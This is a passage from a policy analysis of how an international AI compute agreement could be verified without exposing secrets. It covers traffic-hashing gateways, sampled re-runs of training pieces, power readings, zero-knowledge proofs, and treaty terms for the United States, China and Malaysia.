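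The laboratory also needs to know that the verifier's processor sends only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the laboratory a copy of everything sent, which it compares with hashes it has calculated itself. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope. A modern chip is far harder to inspect because, as researchers have shown, someone at the factory can sabotage it without changing its visible layout.

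The gateway sometimes needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result as long as it can't predict the other's number.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 comparable devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But the exchange doesn't have to guard against a hostile government controlling its recorders, and nobody has yet tested the AI gateway against an attacker.

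The gateway makes it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it can't monitor what happens inside. It also depends on guards and sensors to make sure there is no other connection.

### Limiting unexplained information in outputs

Undeclared work is of little use to a laboratory if the results can't leave the building, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a system based on this. A device controlled by the verifier records hashes of the encrypted traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the laboratory has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can contain.

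The laboratory could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the laboratory controls. A zero-knowledge proof could replace both arrangements. The system is still a proposal, but a prototype is planned.

According to Cankaya and colleagues, one widely used language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of about 152,000, so a token could carry up to about 17 bits of information. Earlier research found that re-running the model with the same settings left only about 0.1 bit per token unexplained. This remainder exists because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them.

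Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, even at a tenth of a bit, 200,000 busy chips would produce about 40 million unexplained bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the cheater controls every output.

Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix this, because nothing would be left unexplained. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published software for this in 2026 that reportedly slows its model very little. If other developers can do the same, the largest known gap in the gateway design could nearly close.

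### One training run, checked by sample

Sampling lets the verifier test a small part of the work and draw a conclusion about the rest. Cankaya's walk-through follows a single user's request, but checking a training run would need recorders on the much faster links between chips, or a guarded perimeter around the whole cluster. The proposals Ansari reviews for verifying training rely on snapshots, saved copies of the unfinished model.

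Suppose a laboratory declares the run from the earlier example: 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips over 60 days. A check could go like this:

1. The laboratory gives the verifier hashes of its code and training data.
2. It divides the run into 10,000 pieces of about nine minutes each. After each piece it saves a snapshot, notes which data it used, and sends the verifier a hash of both.
3. Once the hashes have arrived, the verifier picks 300 pieces at random.
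4. For each one, the laboratory feeds the starting snapshot, the code and the data into a jointly secured cluster on its own premises.
5. The cluster confirms that everything matches the hashes, re-runs the piece and compares the result with the next snapshot.
6. The verifier receives a pass or a fail, along with the hash of any piece that failed.

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

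1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and the verifier needs 3,000 to reach 95%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, which makes the method especially useful for large countries. In this single run, 1% of the work is 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶. But if a country had five million such chips, 1% of their work over the same 60 days would reach that threshold. If each record covered the same amount of work and 1% of the records were false, 300 checks across the whole country would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

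Sampling also weakens the link between assurance and disclosure. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to join, the disclosure cost rose with the square of the chance of detection, and the other members wanted at least a 30% chance. With sampling, 36 checks would provide that chance if 1% of the records were false. Increasing the number of checks to 300 raises the chance to 95%, while an honest state reveals only that it passed 264 more checks. But it also puts more of its secrets through the shared cluster, so it would lose more if the cluster leaked.

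Sampling can only test records that exist. To cover unrecorded computation, Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre's operator shows that too little chip time is unexplained for a violation to have occurred. The 100,000 chips provide six million chip-days in 60 days. If verified records explain 95% of that time, the remaining 300,000 chip-days would be enough for about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

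### The shared cluster

Cankaya proposes putting at least three computers in the cluster: one trusted by the laboratory, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each from a different supplier. All receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the cluster only if all their outputs match. A sabotaged computer could block a result, but it couldn't forge one or leak extra information on its own.

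Each side's computer also has two parts. An ordinary AI chip does the heavy calculation, while a much simpler device holds the expected answer and compares the chip's result with it. The AI chip never receives that answer, so tampering with the chip can't produce a false match.

The whole cluster might fit in three server racks, small enough to guard very closely. It would need this protection because it would handle models and customers' data, and Cankaya thinks that even a leak of a few bits could matter. A computer made to malfunction deliberately could leak one bit with each fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

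Re-running long pieces would also take too much computing. In the example, 300 pieces amount to 3% of the run, which would occupy 1,000 chips in each of the three computers for six months. If the laboratory divided the run into a million pieces of about five seconds, the same 300 checks would take less than two days. But it would have to save a hundred times as many snapshots, which at 10 terabytes each would take up 10 million terabytes. Designers will probably have to choose a length between these two.

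Honest records can also fail to reproduce because of hardware faults. If one in a thousand did, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A verifier that treated every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but a cheat could exploit one that accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failures.

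### How far access improves a power reading

A power meter reveals less than a re-run, but it is also weaker proof of compliance. The hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out fell in steps from 1.16 to 0.059 as the verifier gained more access or made more assumptions. Each row of the table includes the access and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier has | Hidden computation it can't rule out, as a multiple of declared capacity | Source of the improvement |
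| --- | --- | --- |
| A perfect meter, and confirmation that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 | |
| A re-run of the declared work under known conditions | 0.34 | Access |
| An assumption that hidden work would resemble certain parts of a language model | 0.071 | Assumption |
| An assumption that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | Assumption |
| A trusted reading of the power the chip uses for everything except calculation | 0.030 | Access |

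Even the figure of 1.16 requires more than a meter, because someone has to confirm that the declared work ran. Re-running that work makes the largest difference. For a data centre capable of 10²⁶ operations a month, it would raise the minimum time for a secret run at the threshold from less than a month to about three months. The fall from 0.34 to 0.059 is less reassuring because it depends on what a cheater chooses to run, and a verifier can't inspect work it doesn't know about.

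The re-run also helps only if the verifier knows how fast the chip's internal clock was running, because clock speed affects how much energy each operation uses. No method for observing clock speed is ready to deploy, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually pick up the clock's signal. Kimpson and colleagues find that without such a method, the figure stays at about 1, so the verifier learns almost nothing from a re-run beyond what the meter already shows.

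A lack of trust causes problems here too. The 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the laboratory's, and three more chips of the same model did agree to within 2–3%. But a suspicious government might prefer to use chips from its own manufacturer. If their energy use differed by as much as Kimpson and colleagues consider plausible between manufacturers, the figure would rise to about 0.54.

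Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's built-in energy counter instead of an outside meter, and they give no figure for a whole data centre. The direction of their result is more reliable than the exact values. Assurance improved most when the verifier gained access to the declared work itself, so a useful power check would probably still need the shared cluster or something similar.

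### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A well-known illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves a colour-blind man and two balls that are identical except in colour. His friend wants to convince him that the colours differ. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours always knows, but a bluffer would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the man strong evidence that the colours differ without revealing which ball is which colour.

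A laboratory might prove, for example, that a model with a certain hash produced a certain output. It calculates the proof on its own machines, so no outside device needs access to the model, and the verifier can check the proof on any computer. But the proof shows only that one calculation was correct, so the verifier would still need something like the network recorder to know what else the data centre was doing.

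The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya relies on results from zkLLM, a system published in 2024 that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Running the model on the same text takes that chip less than a second. Proofs may have become faster since then, and a survey that Cankaya cites suggests that specialised hardware could make them 10 to 100 times faster.

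Sampling makes even this overhead manageable for checking how a laboratory uses a finished model. One hundred chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules.

Frontier models are much larger. zkLLM's tests suggest that the number of chips needed rises with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many, or 0.5% of the fleet. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested. If the number of chips rose in direct proportion to size, the same assurance would take 5% of the fleet, which a company would be much less willing to give up.

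Training is harder to prove because each step processes millions of tokens, and learning from text takes roughly three times as much calculation as reading it. If proving time grew in proportion to the calculation, one chip would need about 54 days to prove a single step with four million tokens, even for the 13-billion-weight model. Proving 300 sampled steps would occupy 1,000 chips for more than two weeks. For a model 100 times larger, the same chips would need more than five months on the square-root estimate.

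The proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet built one that exactly reproduces an AI chip's rounding. Standard proof systems also require the laboratory to publish the model's layout, such as its number of layers. A newer method reveals only the model's approximate size, but so far it works only for a type of network used mainly to recognise images.

### Checks that need an expert's judgement

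Some rules can't be reduced to a calculation. An agreement might ban models that give useful help with biological weapons, and deciding whether a model does so may take an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checks of this kind can't in general be zero-knowledge, however much computing the two sides use.

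The paper's example is a company that claims to have designed a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests. If the verifier never sends the molecule for testing, it can't tell an honest company from one that invented the results. If it does send the molecule, it learns the company's secret. The proof assumes that nobody can predict the test results, so it may still be possible to keep some checks private. The result doesn't apply to rules about quantities, such as the number of operations in a training run.

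Chiesa and colleagues also found a workaround in which the expert or laboratory signs each answer cryptographically. The company can then prove that it holds genuine signed answers without showing them to the verifier. But the signer sees the secret and has to be honest. In an AI agreement, both governments would have to find an expert body they trusted with their models, which is much the same problem as finding a trusted inspector.

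### What inspectors could use sooner

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Ansari rates these inspections as deployable now, though inspectors would learn more about the site than they would from a hash.

Limiting the connections between chips would reveal less. Inspectors might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips that could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text contains very little data, but would be of little use in a large training run, which needs far more data to pass between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code.

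The limits would suit a data centre that never needs to train large models, but not a laboratory's main cluster. They may also become less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

### If the hardware or the cryptography fails later

After a failure, the risk to a member's secrets depends mostly on what the verifier already holds. A verifier with encrypted copies of a laboratory's files could store them for years and read them once someone broke the encryption. Cankaya's design avoids this risk by preventing confidential data from leaving the monitored building, even in encrypted form.

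Hashes are safer to hand over because a hash is far shorter than the file behind it, so even a serious flaw in the hashing method would not let the verifier reconstruct a model. Such a flaw could let the laboratory replace an old record with a false one that has the same hash, which would weaken the verifier's assurance without exposing the laboratory's secrets. The main risk to confidentiality is that someone who can guess a file's exact contents can confirm the guess. The laboratory can prevent this by adding random data to the file before hashing it.

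Some zero-knowledge proofs hide the secret so completely that no future computer could extract it. If the mathematical assumption behind them failed, a cheat could only forge new proofs. Other proofs protect the secret only while a mathematical problem stays hard to solve, so old proofs could reveal it if someone learns to solve the problem. Cankaya mentions types that should withstand quantum computers, but their proofs are larger.

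A failure of attestation would be harder to recover from. Someone who broke a chip's protected area could read whatever was inside and sign false statements, and the verifier would no longer know which earlier statements to believe. Ansari adds that manufacturers build some of the cryptography into the chip, so they can't repair it with a software update. A member might have to replace its chips, or the agreement might have to do without attestation for years.

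A breach of the shared cluster would expose the pieces inside it at the time. Wiping the cluster's memory after each check would limit the loss. An attacker would also have to defeat several different computers at once to get data out unnoticed.

Designers can look for leaks before they deploy a system. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks. He cautions that the work does not show that a whole agreement could keep evidence of compliance separate from secrets if a hostile state tried to extract them.

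A leak is also harder to reverse than a loss of confidence in a verification method. If the laboratory still has its old records, the verifier can ask for new checks with a better method, but a rival that has learned a training technique can't be made to forget it. A government whose secrets will still matter in ten years therefore has good reason to insist that the verifier hold only hashes and verdicts, even if other methods would be cheaper or ready sooner.

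## Designing an AI computing agreement that states and firms will join

Ansari finds that the main treaty proposals all depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the standard governments would need. An agreement that starts in the next few years will therefore have to collect more than hashes and verdicts, and verifiers would at first have to rely on chip counts, site lists and power readings. Its terms will have to protect members where the technology can't, and reward them enough to accept the exposure that remains.

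### Rules for handling the records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which members would register their AI chips, with serial numbers where available. Smugglers have brought many American chips into China, and the serial numbers could lead American investigators to the companies that sold them. China would therefore have a reason to leave those chips off the list even if it kept within every limit on training. A verifier that found them could mistake an effort to protect suppliers for a secret training project.

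Members could reduce this problem by promising to use the records only to judge compliance, much as tax treaties generally limit the use of exchanged information to tax purposes. They could also grant an amnesty for any chip that its owner declares before a deadline. But investigators can't forget a lead they have seen, and Congress would probably object to excusing past smuggling.

Sensitive records are safest in the inspected party's own building, in a store that opens only with two keys, one held by each side. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the premises instead of taking a copy. The inspected party could still destroy the store in a crisis. If the verifier held hashes of the records, it would know that records were missing but not what they contained.

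Keeping the only copy of the data on site also makes a time limit on how long it is kept believable, because the inspected party can watch the deletion. An agreement might require power readings to be deleted once a training run has passed its checks and the period for disputes has ended. Deletion would protect the laboratory from better methods of analysis in the future, although those methods might also have exposed past cheating.

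Firms need their own right of appeal, because a government may give up a company's secret for something it wants more. The confidentiality commission under the chemical weapons treaty considers disputes between a member state and the organisation, so a company depends on its government to bring a complaint. An appeal is most useful before the disclosure, but it takes time. In the earlier example, a run on 100,000 chips lasted about a month, so a ten-day appeal could use up a third of the warning time. The verifier could seal the evidence while a panel deliberated, but the appeal would still delay its discovery of any violation.

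The inspected party could support the audit that Daley wants by keeping a log of every question the verifier asked and a copy of every answer that left the building. These records would show whether the verifier took more than the rules allowed, but not what an inspector remembered or what an intelligence agency inferred by combining the answers with satellite images.

### Secrecy in the MIRI draft

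The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much stricter than an agreement to exchange warnings. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²², a threshold that 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week. Many universities and small companies would therefore have to disclose their work. An executive council, with only the United States and China as its initial members, would oversee a technical body that coordinates the checks.

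| Subject | What the draft requires | How it protects secrets | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs that need approval | All code and training data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Supervised, logged access; inspectors can't remove data | Inspectors can remember methods, and the technical body can request copies of the model |
| Chips | A register within 120 days, then updates at least every 90 days | A general duty of secrecy | The register goes to both great powers |
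| Use of chips | Continuous checks at data centres | More automation and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites | A cheat has a reason to work at a sensitive site |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | Both sides approve the inspectors, who report only what is relevant | The United States or China can veto any inspection |

The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but it would also have to give the United States and China everything it received or generated, without filtering. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions. That is realistic, but a laboratory in a third country would then be disclosing its work to two foreign governments. Another article of the agreement bars members from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators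 would need to state that this article overrides the duty to share, because the technical body could hold copies of those models.

The veto would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites, a power no other member would have. The draft would therefore give the least assurance about the two countries most able to break its rules. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, gives an inspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

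Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, while New START required only three months' notice. Scher and colleagues propose these terms to stop a country from building up its chip industry as a member and then withdrawing. The terms suit a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, but a government unsure about the disclosures would be reluctant to accept such strict exit terms.

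### Revealing a little at a time

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages. The United States and China would first track chips and make limited declarations. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering the location and capacity of data centres but not algorithms or model weights. They would also notify each other of major training runs. They would bring the full treaty into effect only after testing ways to check how chips are used.

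Disclosing in stages reduces what a state can lose while it is still unsure about the others. Suppose a state would gain 30 from full membership and lose 24 from the disclosures, and there is a 40% chance that the deal collapses before the benefits arrive. If the state discloses everything at the start, it can expect to lose 6 (0.6 × 30 − 24). If it loses only 4 in the first stage, learns whether the deal will survive, and risks the other 20 only if it will, it can expect to gain 2 (0.6 × (30 − 20) − 4).

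A state that declares its sites gradually could adjust later lists to match what its rivals had already found. To prevent this, it could hand over a hash of its complete inventory at the start and then reveal the inventory one part at a time. A state that had left out a data centre could not add it later without exposing the omission. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed this kind of escrow in 2019 for North Korea's nuclear sites.

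Access should grow only after the checks pass tests that both sides accept. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI would need a much faster version. Daley suggests that laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists begin with parallel or unofficial exercises before governments commit to treaty positions. Testers should use threats agreed in advance, disclose their funding and let others repeat the tests. Opponents of an agreement would then find it harder to invent a technical objection at the last moment.

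American advisers disagree about how soon to start work on verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the new dialogue between the two governments to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations over export controls or access to American models. IFP, a think tank, wants the same dialogue to prepare verification measures. Joint tests of a power meter could satisfy both, since the tests would reveal very little and commit neither country to a treaty.

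Starting with light checks is easier for a warning agreement than for a pause, which in Gan's model needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. According to Gan, the recommended plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a five-year pause. Gan's illustrative agreement lasts much less than five years, even at half the expected cost of monitoring. If both countries also make verified commitments to safety research, the limit in the standard case rises from 18.9 months to 25.5.

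### Equal rules for unequal rivals

New START gave the United States and Russia the same inspection quotas and reporting dates, so each could see that it was not disclosing more than the other. An AI agreement could do the same by having both sides open matching parts of their inventories on the same day.

The same inspection rules can burden some countries more than others. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If inspectors visited ten sites a year in each country, they would see half the sites in a country with 20 but only a tenth in a country with 100. Reducing the smaller country's quota to two would equalize the exposure but cut the chance of finding a single violating site there from 50% to 10%.

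The country with more computing power may have more valuable methods to lose, so it's unclear which side equal rules would favour. Negotiators could keep the quotas equal and let each side name a few sites where inspectors would use only automated checks. The number of these sites would have to be small, because a secret project could be at one of them.

### Rewards for members and limits on outsiders

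A country that hosts data centres but has no rival to inspect gains little from reciprocity, so it needs another reason to join. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies share the benefits of AI with states that regulate their most advanced developers. These could include cash, computing capacity or cheaper access to AI models. Members would deny chips and large-scale cloud computing to states that stayed out. The bargain loosely follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology.

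O'Keefe recognises that a member could take the shared chips and models and then leave. Services carry less risk than goods because a country that rents computing power loses it when it leaves. CNAS (2025) similarly recommended offering useful AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for advanced computing of their own. But a government that wants independence from American suppliers may not see such services as a reward. A jointly owned data centre might suit it better, and Harack and colleagues judge that members can already verify agreements to pool resources.

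Chips are a particularly awkward reward for a rival's disclosures because they would also increase how much the rival had to disclose. In Gan's example, a rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up during a pause in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies more on trade limits. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. Members would stop exporting AI chips to uncertified countries and stop importing goods whose supply chains included AI from them. Each member might also have to enforce these limits to keep its own certificate, in which case a government that made an exception for a friendly outsider would risk its own access to members' markets.

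National regulators would check companies, so a company would not have to admit foreign inspectors. A country without the necessary staff could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf. The Financial Action Task Force similarly assesses countries' rules and leaves each government to supervise its own banks. But a national regulator may be lenient with a company its government considers strategically important. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could move a forbidden project to an army data centre.

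The import ban would be even harder to apply. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted members' trade in those chemicals with outsiders. Its members also considered banning imports from outsiders of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Customs officers would similarly struggle to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped to design a shirt or a car. Limits on chips are more practical because inspectors can recognise a chip.

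Companies also need a reason to support the agreement, because they can lobby against ratification. AI companies could join trial inspections early enough to change the methods, as chemical companies did. Faster export licences would be a useful reward if governments guaranteed them for long enough to cover the cost of the disclosures.

### Suppliers that ask fewer questions

A competing supplier can undermine most of these terms. Suppose chips from members are worth 30 to a host country and the required disclosures cost it 8. If the host has no other source of chips, it will accept a disclosure cost of up to 30. If another supplier offers chips worth 21 and requires no disclosures, the limit falls to 9 and the host only just joins. If those chips improve and become worth 24, the limit falls to 6 and the host stays out. Members could win it back by cutting the disclosure cost to 5, but they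 would have to cut it again after the next improvement.

The host could also join, stop at an early stage, and fill its next data centre with unmonitored chips. Threatening to suspend its benefits would then be less effective. Depositors made a similar choice when they moved money to tax havens with fewer treaties, and Egypt could buy Russian reactors without accepting the Additional Protocol.

Members' own companies would add to the pressure for weaker checks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that Washington should use chips as leverage in deals with countries aligned with neither the United States nor China. It also warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from large foreign markets. Each sale lost to a competitor gives those companies another argument against strict checks.

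O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions and notes that it is trying to build an independent chip industry. An alliance without China would therefore leave out the most likely competing supplier, which is a strong practical reason to include China from the beginning. Scher and colleagues' coalition would do so. It would normally approve chip sales between members and would refuse sales to outsiders. Other governments might object that the two great powers had formed a cartel, and Chinese officials could still ignore sales that broke the rules.

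### Waiting for the necessary members

A country that joins early may disclose its secrets under an agreement that its rivals never enter. A clause that delays the obligations until certain states have ratified would prevent this. Those states should include the main chip suppliers as well as the United States and China, because otherwise a country outside the agreement could still buy the chips that members refused to sell it.

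When an agreement cannot take effect without certain members, each of them can block it or demand concessions for joining. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and it never has. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once its members included countries responsible for 55% of developed countries' emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not reach that figure without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

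An AI agreement could reduce this leverage by naming only the United States and China and requiring the other members to account for, say, 80% of the remaining chip production and large data centres. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because it makes most advanced AI chips and China would not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

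### Fewer members or weaker rules

Most governments obey most of their treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this is often because the treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that a broad, demanding agreement would work with little enforcement. A treaty that requires large changes gives its members more to gain by cheating, and probably needs stronger enforcement.

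Later evidence fits this argument, though not perfectly. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between the depth of cooperation and the extent of enforcement was 0.74. More demanding agreements therefore tended to have more enforcement, but the correlation does not show that enforcement made them work. In laboratory games, groups provided less of a shared benefit when members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement than when compliance was guaranteed, partly because a stable coalition needed more members when compliance was not guaranteed.

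Political scientists have argued about whether treaties change behaviour or mostly attract states that would have complied anyway. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were more likely to comply with it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference came from which governments chose to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found that accepting the rule had an effect. The first members of an AI agreement may likewise be countries with little to change. If so, their good record would not prove that the checks could restrain a determined rival.

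Suppose the leading country has 60% of the world's AI computing, its rival has 20% and everyone else has the remaining 20%. A strict agreement between the first two, with a 90% chance of detecting a violation, scores 72% on a crude measure that multiplies coverage by detection. A looser agreement that everyone joins, with a 30% chance of detection, scores only 30%. But if the rival refuses to join the strict version, the leader will probably stay out too, which would reduce the score to zero.

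The strictest terms the rival will accept therefore matter more than the number of members. Smaller countries could join under lighter rules, as states with very little nuclear material do under IAEA safeguards. Saudi Arabia was slow to replace that arrangement, so to avoid similar delays, an AI agreement should apply the full rules automatically once a country has enough chips.

The training threshold also affects how many parties must disclose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A low threshold catches more dangerous projects as algorithms improve, but it also covers thousands of firms with secrets to protect and no interest in frontier AI. A threshold of 10²⁶ would initially affect very few companies, but members would have to lower it as smaller runs became more capable, and each reduction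 would create new opponents.

### One design for three countries

Daley's warning agreement is a reasonable starting point because it would not limit how powerful models could become. Members would have to declare large training runs in advance and let a monitor follow them. Suppose the threshold for declaring a run is 10²⁶ operations, the leading state is the United States, its rival is China, and Malaysia hosts data centres that companies from both countries use.

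In the first year, the United States and China would exchange hashes of their complete chip inventories and reveal their national totals on the same day. Malaysia's regulator would report the total capacity of its large data centres. In the second year, all three countries would declare sites above 10 megawatts and give notice of large training runs, and inspectors would count chips at a random sample of sites. If an American or Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, its home government would declare the run and the Malaysian regulator would confirm how much chip time the run used. The company could hide the run only if both reports were false or incomplete.

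Checks on the computations themselves would begin only after each side had tried and failed to steal secrets from the shared cluster. Sensitive records would stay on site. The secretariat would send a verdict to both governments, whose analysts could examine disputed evidence without copying it. Foreign inspectors would visit Malaysian data centres outside the agreed sample only if the regulator's figures conflicted with other evidence.

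| | United States | China | Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Reveals** | Large runs, sites and chip numbers; later, samples of work inside the shared cluster | The same, on the same dates | Data centre capacity and customers' use of chips for large runs |
| **Gains** | Warning of Chinese runs and a better count of China's chips | Warning of American runs and an amnesty for smuggled chips that it declares | Easier chip licences, help with monitoring and a seat on the appeals panel |
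| **Would still object** | Notice helps China catch up, and China may obstruct enforcement | It exposes a larger share of its sites and gets no advanced chips | It opens its data centres but can't inspect either great power |

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, objects that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. This design limits that risk because China's main benefit is a continuing flow of American notices, which Washington could stop as soon as China withheld its own.

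The objection about losing a lead is harder to answer. In the earlier example, with a leak worth 10, the leader would join only if it estimated its chance of a permanent lead at below 20%. Better custody rules that reduced the leak to 4 would raise that threshold to 26%. This change would help persuade a hesitant administration, but not one that expected to win.

China could reasonably worry that an inventory showing where its data centres are would help the United States choose targets or tighten export controls. Opening the inventory in stages and restricting how members use it would reduce the risk of tighter export controls more than the risk of targeting. If Chinese leaders mainly wanted advanced chips, these protections would not satisfy them. Offering chips as part of the agreement would make it harder to verify and would meet strong opposition in Congress.

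Malaysia's decision would depend more on its alternatives. If American and Chinese suppliers both required membership, easier licences would probably be worth the disclosures. Malaysia might still object to the lighter rules for American cloud companies operating there. Equal licensing terms would remove that objection, but the American companies that now benefit from the difference would lose that advantage.

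The United States and China could start the agreement without Malaysia, provided they limited chip sales to it and watched for large new data centres there. But the United States would have little reason to reveal its own training runs if China refused to join. Negotiators should therefore settle what the two rivals will disclose to each other before offering terms to countries that host data centres, while leaving those countries able to change the rules that apply to them.
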